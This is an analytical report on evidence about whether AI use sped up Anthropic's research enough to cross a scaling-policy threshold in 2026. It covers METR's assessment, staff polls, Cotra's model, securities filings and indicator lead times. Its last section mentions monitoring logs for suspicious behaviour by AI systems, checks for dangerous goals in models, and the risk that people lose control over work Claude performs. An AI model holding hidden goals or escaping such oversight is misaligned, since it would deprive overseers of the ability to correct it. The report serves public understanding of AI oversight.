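The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If we treat it as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are relative to each other, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As explained earlier, a ratio of growth rates depends on the scale, and here the choice of scale moves the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

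METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace could look like an acceleration.

Adding unreleased models made the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz reports that it raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The newer internal models continued to improve quickly after Mythos Preview, so it is harder to argue than with public models alone that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed. METR dated each of these internal models by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so these dates do not include the delay between internal use and release.

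A mixture of the two explanations also fits. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a substantial jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the later points quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and scores that differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, and inferred that they were versions of the same underlying models. If so, those two internal models add little independent evidence about the trend.

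### How much of it was AI?

The threshold also requires a plausible link to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. METR judged that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

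Another researcher described how AI could have such an effect, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them with AI assistance.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff had reported a speedup of about 4 times in April, and heavy users had reported a median of 2 times in November 2025. We can't tell how much of this sixfold rise is real. It would still be informative if every figure were inflated by the same factor, but Anthropic asked different people different questions each time, so the factor may have changed.

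More output may not produce proportionally more progress either. In a discussion of an essay by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one participant said they were testing product ideas faster but finding good ones about as often as before.

Ajeya Cotra argues that a very large personal speed-up is nevertheless what we should expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those improvements:

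pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)
required labour speed-up = (algorithmic speed-up)²

A threefold algorithmic speed-up would need nine times as much labour. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which would need four to nine times as much labour. She raises her labour estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, making each new improvement harder.

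Cotra's figure of ten is close to the twelve in the staff polls, but this is weak confirmation. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Her argument does show why the two numbers in METR's assessment are compatible, because a twelvefold gain in personal speed could produce only a twofold gain in the pace of progress.

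### Had Anthropic already crossed?

Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reasoned that the pace had about doubled and that METR credited most of the acceleration to AI.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. This doesn't conflict with Cotra's judgment, which covered the year up to October.

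A stronger objection concerns the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with an average for March 2024 to October 2025. The policy instead asks what the pace would be now without significant help from AI, and what the fastest extended pace was without it. If AI caused only part of the acceleration, the rest belongs in the baseline:

pace relative to a world without AI help = r / (1 + (1 − s)(r − 1))

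Here r is the pace of progress relative to the past, and s is AI's share of the acceleration. With METR's central figures, r is 2 and s is 80%. The pace without AI would then be 1.2 times the past pace, and AI would have raised it by a factor of 1.67. For AI to raise it by a factor of 2 with the same share, Anthropic would have to be progressing 2.67 times as fast as in the past, which is within the range that wouldn't surprise METR.

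On this strict reading, METR's central estimates don't show the threshold being crossed by October. Cotra is right on a looser reading, which only requires the pace to double relative to the past, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The policy's wording favours the strict reading of the first condition, but the second condition makes more sense if Anthropic meant the looser one. A numerical example in the policy would have settled this beforehand.

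The pace rose more than many people had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks they should have taken the companies' warnings more seriously. But the companies have reasons to exaggerate, so outsiders can't treat such warnings as a reliable indicator until they have a record of how often the warnings were right.

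### The securities filings

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. American companies have to tell investors about their main risks in such filings, and Zinner compares how Anthropic described this one in three successive versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
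| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also cautioned that much of its evidence is "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend can show faster progress only after researchers have done the work and trained the models.

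One day earlier, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. Both documents can be right, because the system card is about one existing model and the filing is about the expected pace across several.

The determination is hard for outsiders to check. METR's review agreement let Anthropic remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could list the kinds of evidence that were missing. These included forecasts for future models, which matter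 most to a determination based on expectations.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

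### Which evidence led, and which lagged

The same evidence can be a lagging indicator of a speedup in research and a leading indicator of the next, more capable model's arrival, so the table classifies it against both events.

| Evidence | Relative to the speed-up in research | Relative to more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated research tests | No longer informative | No longer informative |
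| Spending on research inputs | Leading | Leading |
| Algorithmic efficiency, measured internally | Roughly coincident | Leading |
| Staff surveys and polls | Roughly coincident, but badly scaled | Leading |
| Share of code that Claude writes | Leading or coincident | Leading |
| AECI scores of unreleased models | Lagging | Coincident, and leading for public release |
| AECI scores of public models | Lagging by longer | Coincident with release |
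| No reports of an automated field | Lagging | Lagging |
| Forecasts for future models | Leading, if accurate | Leading, if accurate |

The indicators that move earliest have the weakest scales or the least public data. The AECI has a usable scale but lags. Anthropic therefore had to choose between acting on expectations and waiting months for a trend in scores.

The lead times for outsiders depend on which crossing date they accept. The table uses three: July 15, which METR considers plausible; October 29, when METR's access ended; and November 10, when Anthropic declared the threshold met.

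| Public signal | July 15 | October 29 | November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI growth ratios, April 7 | 99 days | 205 days | 217 days |
| "May imminently meet", November 2 | −110 days | −4 days | 8 days |
| METR's assessment, November 5 | −113 days | −7 days | 5 days |

Only the April signal gave outsiders much time to respond, and Anthropic had told them that AI had not caused it. An analyst who responded anyway might have been right for the wrong reason, because the April gains may have come from human research, as Anthropic believed, and AI may have become the main cause later in the year. A record of warnings should therefore include the stated cause of each signal as well as its date.

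None of these lead times is final if the event is defined as a doubling that Anthropic has observed. The company based its November determination on expectations, so it may not have crossed the threshold under that definition yet.

### What the declaration sets in motion

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop training. Its plans under the policy include ambitious security research projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and regular checks for dangerous goals in its models. Anthropic also aims to use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It warned investors that as Claude does more of the company's work, people could lose the ability to understand and control parts of that work.

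Security research and comprehensive logging take time to set up, so it would have been useful to start them well before November. The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding requirements. For example, a threshold at 1.5 times the old pace would probably have been crossed before the company had to argue about whether 1.97 counted as below the threshold of 2.

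The policy also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, including protection of model weights against the most capable attackers. Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt these alone, because it fears that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was still examining how much Anthropic itself had sped up.

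The filing doesn't specify the models Anthropic had in mind, the expected size of the acceleration or a range of dates. Unless the further reports Anthropic has promised on the trend supply these details, nobody will be able to tell later whether the November declaration was a correct warning or a false alarm. METR's evidence on public models won't easily replace them. In their November 20 update, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.
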